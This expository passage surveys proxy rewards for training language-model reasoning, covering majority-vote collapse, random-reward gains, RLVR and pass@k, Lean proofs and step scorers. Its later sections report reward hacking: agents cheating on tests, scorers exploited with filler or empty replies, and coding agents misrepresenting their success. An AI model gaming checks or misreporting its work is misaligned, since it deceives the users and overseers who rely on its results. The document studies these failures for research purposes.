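Sharpening can raise accuracy without teaching the model anything new. Suppose the majority answer is right on 60% of questions. The model answers those questions correctly 50% of the time and the others 10% of the time, so a single answer is right 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34% of the time. If training makes the model always give its majority answer, accuracy rises to 60%. A user could get the same 60% from the untrained model by sampling many answers and taking a vote, though this would take more computation per question.

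In this example accuracy would level off at 60%, but in practice it fell. He, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and tested it on the AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 competitions. Early on, training on majority votes matched or beat training on the true answers on all three tests. The majority-vote reward then kept rising, while accuracy and the share of rewards that agreed with the true answers both declined.

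He, Zuo and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples, and nearly every setting eventually failed. When they combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.005 delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps.

Training was less stable with more samples per question. With 32 samples the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for a full pass through the data. Averaging independent grades reduces random noise in a score, but extra samples from the same model only show more precisely which answer it gives most often, and they make training push harder towards that answer.

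The theorem alone can't explain a complete collapse. He, Zuo and colleagues define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards match those the true answers would give. That requires almost every sample to agree with a wrong majority, even on questions where the majority was once right. The stable-majority assumption must therefore have failed, likely because all questions share model parameters, so an update on one question can change the answers to others.

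### The spurious pattern behind each reward

The five rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding sequence probability made the model more confident, and its answers became very short because every extra token multiplies the reward by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token output has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token output has a probability of about 0.00003.

Training on token-level entropy or average log-probability produced repetition. Both measures are averages, so a model can improve them by adding predictable text. For example, 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have an average log-probability of −0.105. Adding 900 repeated tokens with a probability of 0.99 each raises the average to −0.020, although the repetition adds nothing to the answer.

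He, Zuo and colleagues suggest that correcting sequence probability for length, for instance by using average log-probability, would probably reduce the bias towards short answers. But in their own results, average log-probability was one of the two rewards that led to repetition, so the correction may replace that bias with one towards repetition.

Self-certainty and majority voting declined more gradually and did not collapse within one pass through the data. Majority voting depends only on the final answer, so padding the trace doesn't directly raise the reward. All five results resemble the causal variant of Goodhart's law.

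### Training on one problem at a time

To see whether the early gains came from correcting mistakes, He, Zuo and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 random problems from MATH-500, for 100 passes, with average log-probability as the reward. They tracked whether the model's answer was right when it always wrote its most likely next token. On 22 of the 25 problems, whether the answer was right never changed, and the model became more confident in its original answer, right or wrong. The answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

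The outcome depended on whether the highest-scoring of the eight sampled outputs was usually correct. On the two problems that improved, the model's most likely answer was wrong at first, but its most confident complete output was usually right, and training moved the model towards that output.

Training on wrong answers can still help on other problems. He, Zuo and colleagues picked six problems where the highest-scoring output was mostly wrong and trained a model on each separately. After every run, the model went from wrong to right on two problems outside the training set. But those two problems had also improved when the model trained on them directly, so its confidence already favoured the right answer there. The experiment shows that such gains are possible, but not how common they are.

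### Small datasets and test-time training

Majority-vote training was much more stable on small datasets. He, Zuo and colleagues trained for 600 steps on random subsets of DAPO-17k, ranging from 32 to 16,384 problems. Training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. When they repeated the smaller runs with three random seeds, none of the 32-problem runs collapsed, but all of the 512-problem runs did.

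They suggest that the model memorises answers to a few problems without changing its behaviour elsewhere. After 600 steps on 32 problems, its KL divergence from the original model was 0.057, about half the divergence after training on 512. In a harsher test, they chose 32 problems for which the most frequent of 64 answers was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, the most frequent answer was wrong on every training problem, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved.

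This makes the method a candidate for test-time training, in which a developer trains a model on the questions it has to answer, without giving it the answers. Training on the 40 AMC 2023 problems raised accuracy on both those problems and AIME 2024, and training did not collapse. The result supports limited use of the method, with a small set of questions and a fixed number of steps. A higher average doesn't make the vote reliable on any particular question, so it helps little when a user needs one correct legal answer.

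How long training stays stable also depends on the starting model. Under majority-vote training, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been trained on a reasoning model's outputs, more than 80% of rewards remained accurate throughout. Qwen3-1.7B stayed stable for longer than Qwen3-4B, so a larger model is not necessarily more stable.

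He, Zuo and colleagues propose using the step at which a model collapses to predict how much it would gain from training on true answers. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. They say the test needs no answer key, which is true of the training itself. But finding the step requires a key for at least a sample of questions, because they define collapse by comparing the rewards with true answers.

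### Random and wrong rewards

If training on wrong majority answers can raise scores, the gain may not come from the information in the reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this directly by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on several rewards, some of them deliberately useless. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. After 300 steps, the gains were:

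| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority answer among 64 samples, fixed before training | 27.1 |
| A wrong majority answer | 24.1 |
| Random, with a 50% chance of a reward | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

The majority-vote reward improved accuracy almost as much as an answer key did, but random rewards produced most of the same gain. A developer who tested only the majority-vote reward would not have discovered this. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, rewards based on true answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Llama and OLMo models improved little or became worse when trained with random rewards or rewards for wrong answers.

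Random rewards give the model no push on average, even when most of the rewarded answers are right. GRPO compares each answer with the group average, and when rewards are random, most of the penalised answers are right too. To explain the gains from random rewards, Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in GRPO that stops an update from changing a token's probability by more than a set proportion. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the rule cuts off the push. A token at 0.9 can't reach its upper limit of 1.08, because a probability can't exceed 1. Over many random updates, clipping could therefore favour whatever the model already tends to write.

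One such habit, writing Python code while reasoning, is useful for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model did this in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, although it couldn't run the code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to more than 90%. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points, so a reward that amplifies this habit would help Qwen2.5-Math-7B but harm Llama3.1-8B-Instruct.

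### Model-task alignment

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, extended the comparison to logic tasks. They propose that weak or false rewards work only when the model is already capable of the task, a condition they call model-task alignment. They measure it by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If 2 of 16 answers to a question are right, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@8 is about 77%. A model can therefore be well aligned with a task even if its first answer is usually wrong.

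The table gives some of their results as percentages of correct answers. SynLogic contains synthetic logic puzzles, and BBH contains multi-step reasoning tasks. Operation is one category of KOR-Bench, a benchmark designed to depend little on prior knowledge. Wu, Wang and colleagues class both models as strong on Operation and weak on SynLogic and BBH, but only Qwen as strong on mathematics.

| Model and reward | MATH-500 | SynLogic | BBH | Operation |
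|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 40.8 | 1.5 | 45.2 | 27.2 |
| Correct answer | 71.0 | 42.6 | 62.7 | 82.4 |
| Majority vote | 69.4 | 2.8 | 33.6 | 56.4 |
| Random | 57.5 | 10.2 | 32.7 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before training | 32.5 | 0.8 | 38.6 | 60.4 |
| Correct answer | 38.6 | 21.0 | 49.1 | 76.0 |
| Majority vote | 37.7 | 1.5 | 35.9 | 67.2 |
| Random | 26.8 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 69.2 |

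For Qwen, majority voting was almost as good as an answer key on MATH-500, nearly useless on SynLogic and harmful on BBH. A developer who tested the reward only on mathematics would not have seen these failures. Training with the true answers helped on all four tasks, so the model could learn the logic puzzles from a better reward.

Alignment predicts the broad pattern better than it predicts individual results. Random rewards raised Qwen's score on SynLogic by 8.7 points, even though Qwen is weak on that benchmark. Llama gained 5.2 points on MATH-500 from majority voting, close to the 6.1 it gained from true answers, although random rewards lowered its score. Majority voting slightly lowered both models' scores on KOR-Bench's Counterfactual category, where both count as strong.

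Wu, Wang and colleagues also trained the models on unlabelled test questions for 30 steps. For Llama on Operation, the accuracy of a majority vote among 16 answers rose from 73.6% to 88.4%. Sharpening alone would leave the winner of each vote unchanged, so some of what the model learned on one question must have carried over to others.

### Contaminated benchmarks and other explanations

Qwen's gains may come partly from memorised solutions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%, without having seen the full question. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. If so, even training with random rewards can make the model more likely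 to recall solutions from its training data.

To rule out memorisation, Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Only correct rewards gave steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. The researchers conclude that contamination, rather than mathematical ability, explains the gains on MATH-500. But under the alignment account, random and wrong-answer rewards would also fail here if Qwen is weak at long calculations with decimal answers, so this experiment alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

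Low starting scores exaggerate some of the gains. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that the Qwen base models did much worse on MATH-500 with the official chat template than without it, so much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent improvement only brought it back to the score it had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official and standardised results. They argue that some reported gains were measured from baselines that were too low.

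Contamination can't be the whole explanation. Wu, Wang and colleagues found no sign that either model had memorised Operation, yet both improved on it with random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) also found gains from random rewards on synthetic arithmetic problems. They used checkpoints of OLMo-2, copies of the model saved at different points in its original training. Early checkpoints barely improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but not random ones. But checkpoints saved after the developers had begun adding curated, task-focused data made large gains in some runs with random rewards.

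Mao and colleagues then trained two neighbouring checkpoints on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the answers came from the earlier checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 0.6 percentage points on average and the later one gained 4.5. The later checkpoint's best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average over 16 runs better indicates what a developer would get from a single run. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the role of clipping and argues that stronger models gain because they write fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. Mao and colleagues' result also counts against a simple version of that argument, because both checkpoints learned from the same wrong answers.

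The cause of the gains from random rewards remains unsettled. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping from their runs, the gains were no longer consistent, although some runs still improved by chance. In their revised abstract of February 2026, they attribute the gains to clipping and say that large gains from random rewards may not reflect real improvements in capability. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that the competing studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, and warns that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful.

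A developer can control for all of these explanations by running the same training with random rewards. Wu, Wang and colleagues found that majority voting raised Qwen's score on MATH-500 by 28.6 points, but random rewards raised it by 16.7, so the vote itself accounts for at most about 12 points. For Llama on Operation, majority voting raised the score by 6.8 points and random rewards by 8.8, so there is no evidence that the vote contributed anything.

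## Correct answers and passed tests as a measure of reasoning

Checking answers against a key removes the main weakness of majority voting, because a popular wrong answer no longer earns a reward. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which DeepSeek used for R1, trains a model on such checks. A checked result is harder to inflate than length or confidence, but it is still a proxy for sound reasoning, and how good a proxy depends on what the checking program examines.

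### What the checks measure

| Check | How it works | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | A program extracts the final answer and compares it with a key | Every step before the answer |
| Unit tests | A program runs the model's code on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones | Behaviour on other inputs, and qualities such as readability |
| Proof checking | A program such as Lean checks each step of a formal proof against fixed rules of logic | Whether the formal statement matches the intended question |

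A correct answer is stronger evidence of good reasoning when it is hard to guess. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right once in 1,000 tries on average, compared with half the time on a yes-or-no legal question.

Unit tests are hard to pass by luck, but they cover only a sample of cases. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a developer might test a hundred of them. Well-chosen tests catch many common mistakes, but a program can pass them all and still fail for a user.

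### Right answers from unsound reasoning

*Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts reasoning traces into four groups. The table adds the reward each group receives from answer matching.

| | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Near ideal: reward 1 | Lucky guess: reward 1 |
| Wrong answer | Near miss: reward 0 | Fully bad: reward 0 |

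A reward based only on correct answers or passed tests gives a lucky guess the same score as a good solution, and a near miss the same score as a hopeless attempt.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a lucky guess. On an AIME 2024 problem about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola, Qwen2.5-32B wrongly assumed that every such rhombus is a square. It made a second mistake about where the diagonals cross, but still reached the correct answer, 480.

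Near misses are harder to define. A mathematical solution that is complete and valid at every step must reach the right answer, so a near miss has to contain some error. Wang and colleagues allow for this by scoring validity from 0 to 1.

Wang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write several reasoning traces for each of a set of questions drawn from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). They checked each final answer with a symbolic solver or by running the code. Human raters separately judged the intermediate steps, with help from arithmetic checkers and code execution. The team then compared these labels with the outcome reward used in GRPO and with the scores of two step scorers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K and R-PRM-7B.

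Both kinds of reward correlated much more strongly with correctness than with validity. Near misses scored almost as low as fully bad traces, and lucky guesses scored about as high as near-ideal traces. This is true almost by definition for the outcome reward, but the result for step scorers is more informative because they are meant to grade the steps.

Wang and colleagues propose an additional reward for steps that leave the model's predicted answer stable under slight disturbances to its internal state. Across six mathematics benchmarks, this reward raised the average accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 68.6% to 71.8%, compared with 69.6% for ordinary GRPO. But those benchmarks also count only final answers, so the gain doesn't show that the reasoning became sounder, and neither does stability, since a wrong answer can also be stable.

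### When rewarding answers favours sound reasoning

A reward that ignores the reasoning can still improve it if sound reasoning leads to right answers more often. Wen and colleagues prove this for a simplified version of GRPO with large groups of answers. Let p be the share of traces with sound reasoning, α the chance that a sound trace ends in the right answer, β the same chance for an unsound trace, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. The average advantages are

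sound traces: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

unsound traces: −p(α − β)/σ

If α is greater than β, training makes sound traces more likely on average. The size of the effect depends on how easy the answer is to guess. The table compares two invented task types in which 20% of traces are sound and sound traces reach the right answer 90% of the time.

| | Whole-number answers (β = 0.01) | Yes-or-no answers (β = 0.5) |
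|---|---|---|
| Right answers that come from unsound reasoning | 4% | 69% |
| Average advantage of sound traces | 1.8 | 0.65 |
| Average advantage of unsound traces | −0.46 | −0.16 |

On the yes-or-no questions, most of the rewarded traces are unsound. Training still favours sound reasoning on average, but much more weakly.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that α, the probability that sound reasoning gives a right answer, may not always exceed β, the probability that unsound reasoning does. A model may have learned a bias that happens to give right answers, and training could then reinforce it. The theorem also compares averages over all unsound traces. Training would reinforce a particular shortcut that works 95% of the time more strongly than sound reasoning that works 90% of the time.

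Rewarding correct answers can also stop improving a model's reasoning while flaws remain. Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 mathematics questions and used a model judge to check the reasoning traces. After 180 steps, the trained model answered most of the easier questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of those correct answers still had flawed reasoning. GRPO relies on differences in reward between answers to the same question, so once every answer is correct, further training on that question can't remove the flaws.

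### Does training teach new reasoning?

In 2025 researchers disagreed about whether RLVR improves a model's reasoning or only makes it more likely to give answers it could already find. The disagreement is partly about how to measure success.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. They argue that if a model could already solve a problem within a realistic number of attempts before RLVR, the training hasn't taught it a new ability. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others.

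| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's pass@1 but slightly lowered its pass@256. This can happen if training makes the model's attempts less varied. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training raises the first problem's success rate to 90% and lowers the second's to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@256 falls to 50%.

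Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On AIME 2024, the original Qwen2.5-7B could solve 23 of the 30 problems given enough attempts. A version trained with RLVR could solve 19, all of them among the original 23. Training on the traces of a stronger model, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k. However, with three of the six RLVR algorithms they compared, PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++, pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test was slightly higher after training than before.

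Wen and colleagues object that pass@k rewards luck. Someone guessing the answer to an AIME problem at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. They therefore used CoT-Pass@K, which also requires correct reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR, and had an 8-billion-parameter model check each trace three times.

The original model caught up with the trained one on ordinary pass@k and sometimes overtook it, as Yue and colleagues had found. But the trained model stayed well ahead on CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024 on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

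| Measure | Trained model compared with the original | Conclusion it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | Clearly better | Training improves reasoning |
| pass@k with large k | Level or worse | Training makes known answers likelier |
| CoT-Pass@K | Better on AIME at every K | Training makes reasoning sounder |

The third result also depends on the task. On MATH-500 and AMC 2023, the original model needed only a few attempts to find a correct solution, so the benefit of training was less clear. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems with free-form answers, the trained model did no better than the original. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

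Luck can't account for all of Yue and colleagues' results. They found the same crossover in programming, where passing every test by guesswork is nearly impossible. They also removed the AIME 2024 problems that the model could sometimes guess without reasoning, and the trend remained on the other 18. In a small manual check of traces for the hardest of these problems, they found at least one sound solution from the original model for five of the six problems they could classify. Wen and colleagues checked far more traces but relied mainly on a model judge. Running the same judge three times reduces random errors but not consistent ones.

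Pass@1 and pass@256 also suit different uses. Someone who needs a single answer benefits from a higher pass@1, even if the untrained model could have found the answer in 256 attempts. Pass@256 matters in practice only if something, such as a proof checker, can pick out the right attempt.

Together, the results support the view that RLVR, as used in these experiments, mostly made models more likely to produce solutions they could already produce. Writing sound solutions more often is still an improvement in reasoning, and the limit found in these experiments may not apply to all training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) traces the limit to problems so hard that every sampled answer fails, which leaves the model nothing to learn from. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers contains a correct one only 1.6%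 of the time. The paper argues that controlling the order of training problems through a curriculum can help models get past this limit.

### Gains on one coding benchmark

A model's test results on one set of programming tasks may be a poor guide to its performance on others. SWE-bench gives a model a reported problem from a real software project and runs the project's tests on the model's fix. Model developers often present SWE-bench scores as evidence of general coding ability.

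*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), challenges the claim that optimizing models for benchmarks makes them better at coding in general. It describes benchmarks built around Django, a Python framework for making websites, and reports tests of foundation models and of checkpoints trained on records of attempts at SWE-bench tasks.

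Training on SWE-bench trajectories brought little or no gain on the Django tasks or on LiveCodeBench, a separate benchmark of programming problems. Unfamiliar code is unlikely to explain the weak transfer to the Django tasks, because Django is one of the projects SWE-bench draws on. Training on one kind of Django task also did not transfer to the others. Models often ranked differently on different benchmarks.

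A case study of one framework can't establish how often gains fail to transfer, but it can show that a higher SWE-bench score does not by itself establish broader ability, even when the tests are sound and the model passes them without cheating. The paper recommends broad assessment for frontier models, suites of several tasks for research, and studies with human users for narrow applications.

### Why a proof in Lean is stronger evidence

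Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof. Lean would have rejected the solution to the rhombus problem at the claim that every rhombus is a square, even though the final answer was right.

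Proof checking leaves the lucky-guess cell of the earlier table almost empty. A model may find a proof by trial and error, but the finished proof is valid however the model found it. Extra attempts don't weaken the check either, whereas a thousand guesses at a number will probably include the right one. Even a million attempts to prove a false statement should all fail, unless the checker has a bug or someone has added a false axiom.

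Answer matching also requires someone to know the answer already. Proof checking doesn't, so it works on open problems. For example, in November 2026 Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* noted the announcement of a Lean proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

People still need to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. If a translator writes "at least" where the original problem says "more than", Lean will check a proof of a different theorem. Reading a statement and its definitions is usually much less work than checking a long proof. Lean checks only the proof, so a proof can pass even if the reasoning trace that led to it contains errors and dead ends.

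Most types of task have no such check because nobody can state in advance exactly what counts as a valid step. A legal argument may depend on how a judge reads the word "reasonable", and a business plan on what customers will do next year. Programming lies in between. Developers can prove that a program meets a formal specification, but they usually rely on tests because few projects have a complete one.

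### How often current models exploit tests

An agent can also pass a test without doing the task, which is a form of reward hacking. In that case, the pass is even less informative about the agent's reasoning than a lucky guess.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, where the AI safety company Gray Swan publishes its tests of 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as having 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), a report in Ukrainian, gives the figures for the Claude and Grok models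 in the table.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. "Far less" means less than models from other developers, so the ranking doesn't show how much either company has improved over time. Gray Swan also counts overstepping boundaries during a task as cheating, not only exploiting a test.

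Cheating rates can be much higher on other tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so about 37% of the passes came from cheating. The strictest instruction cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute also found cheating on cybersecurity tasks in all five frontier models it tested (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

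This much cheating can change which model looks best. If one model passes 50% of tasks but cheats in 40% of those passes, it has solved only 30% of the tasks, fewer than a model that passes 40% and never cheats.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark*, also presented at ICML 2026, found lower rates on tasks that require several uses of software tools. Across 13 models, the rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a model in DeepSeek's R1 series. These studies differ in their models, tasks and definitions, so their results can't be combined into one overall rate.

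Uncertainty also comes from how cheating is detected. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that researchers usually rely on human inspection or model judges, and that both can miss cheating or see it where there is none. Efroni's benchmark builds known opportunities to cheat into the tasks, so a program can record when an agent takes one. On programming tasks in *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a model judge was very good at spotting clear cases of cheating, and that extra tests hidden from the agent added little.

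Benchmarks also can't show how often agents mislead people in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them.

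## Step-by-step scorers and model judges

An answer key can't separate a sound solution from a lucky guess. Step scorers and model judges grade the reasoning itself and can be used on tasks without an answer key, such as legal analysis. But both are learned models, so their grades contain errors, and training on the grades can teach a model to exploit those errors.

### How developers train a step scorer

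A step scorer learns from traces in which every step has a label. For PRM800K, a mathematics dataset, people labelled about 800,000 steps. A cheaper method has a model finish the solution many times from a given step and labels the step with the share of attempts that reach the right answer. That label measures how often the model succeeds from that step rather than whether the step is valid, so a wrong step can get a high label if the model usually recovers from it.

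A language model can also supply the labels. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this method for 14 subjects. A small Llama model wrote 16 traces for each of 5,750 multiple-choice questions. A larger one, which could see the correct answer, looked for the first step that was wrong, irrelevant or hard to verify. The researchers labelled the steps before it as correct and discarded everything after it. Of the 84,098 traces, 47,163 contained a bad step.

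The researchers checked 90 of these traces by hand. They agreed with the labelling model on 83% of the traces it had passed and 70% of those it had faulted, so they estimate that about 75% of all the traces have the right labels. Their estimate for PRM800K is around 80%.

For each step, the finished scorer reads the question and the trace up to the end of that step, then outputs a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the step is correct. A ten-step trace gets ten numbers, and to rank traces, a developer has to turn each trace's numbers into one.

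### From step scores to one number

Suppose a five-step solution has a bad third step, and the scorer gives the steps 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. The table compares this trace with three others under four rules.

| Trace | Sum | Product | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps, one bad | 3.8 | 0.13 | 0.2 | 0.76 |
| The same trace with five filler steps scoring 0.9 | 8.3 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.83 |
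| Three sound steps scoring 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.73 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Twenty sound steps scoring 0.9 | 18.0 | 0.12 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

The sum ranks the flawed five-step trace above the sound three-step one. It also more than doubles when the model adds filler, because every extra step with a positive score raises the total. The average is harder to inflate, but filler still reduces the effect of the bad step.

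The product has the opposite bias. Each step multiplies it by a number below 1, so twenty sound steps score slightly lower than five steps with an obvious mistake. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines the reward for each step as the logarithm of its estimated probability of being correct, so adding steps can only lower the total. Whether extra steps raise or lower a sum therefore depends on the scale of the scores.

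The minimum step score depends only on the worst step, so correct filler steps don't affect it. But it doesn't show whether a trace has one bad step or four, and a single scoring error can give a good trace a low score.

The rule for combining step scores seems to matter little when choosing among finished answers. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared the minimum, average, product and last of the step scores and found only marginal differences, with the minimum slightly ahead. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues also preferred the minimum, but neither group included the plain sum.

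### Sums and minimums in reinforcement learning

The rule matters much more in training, because the model can change how many steps it writes and what kind. Reinforcement learning usually credits each step with the sum of all rewards from that step onwards. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a step scorer on PRM800K and used it to compare this sum with a rule based on the minimum, which credits every step up to the worst one with the lowest score and gives later steps nothing.

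To apply the rule without rewriting the training code, they multiply each step's score rᵢ by a weight and then add up the results as usual:

weight of step i = e^(−rᵢ/T) / Σ e^(−rⱼ/T)

The sum is over all steps j. With T = 0.1, the value they used, the bad step in the five-step example gets 99.6% of the weight, and the weighted scores add up to 0.203, almost exactly the minimum.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the ordinary sum collapsed at step 25. By step 80 the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. In a typical failure, the scorer gave high scores to the opening steps, where the model discussed the problem, and low scores to incorrect steps in the solution, so the model learned to write only the discussion.

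With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The model needed only about 30% as many training steps to match the MATH-500 accuracy of a model trained on answer checks. This speed is the main attraction of step scores, because they show where a solution went wrong, not just that it did.

Reward hacking still began at step 270, and it eventually appeared in every run that relied on the step scorer alone. The model began giving empty or irrelevant responses such as "Thank you." The scorer rates each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave this harmless first step a high score even though no solution followed. Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems prevented this failure in the main experiments.

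A developer can't fix the problem just by discouraging extra steps. When Cheng and colleagues tried a baseline that penalised responses with many steps, the model put its whole response into a single step, leaving the scorer no separate steps to grade.

### Scorers in law, biology and other subjects

Most step scorers are trained on mathematics. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues tested two of them, Math-Shepherd and Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM, on college-level questions in other subjects. Llama-3.1-8B generated 16 answers to each question. A plain majority vote counts all answers equally, while a weighted vote counts each answer in proportion to its score. Here, an answer's score was the lowest score among its steps. The table shows how many percentage points the weighting added.

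| Subject | Accuracy of plain vote | Gain with Math-Shepherd | Gain with Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5% | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Biology | 75.4% | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Law | 35.9% | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| History | 49.2% | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | −0.1 | 0.3 |

With about 150 questions per subject, the smallest gains amount to less than one question. The scorers did little harm here because a weighted vote with uninformative weights is close to a plain vote. Best-of-n selection lacks this safeguard because it takes only the top-scoring answer. When the researchers used it, the mathematics scorers failed to beat a plain vote in the other subjects.

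Zeng, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a mathematics scorer on their data from 14 subjects. The resulting scorer, VersaPRM, beat the mathematics scorers in every subject. In law, it gained 7.9% over a plain vote, while Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM gained 1.3%.

The improvement could have come from training on more questions in the test's format, so the researchers also trained two scorers on equal amounts of this data, one using only mathematics and the other a random mixture of subjects. The scorer trained on the mixture did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it. Starting from a Qwen model specialised in mathematics gave worse results, which the researchers attribute to that model's limited general knowledge.

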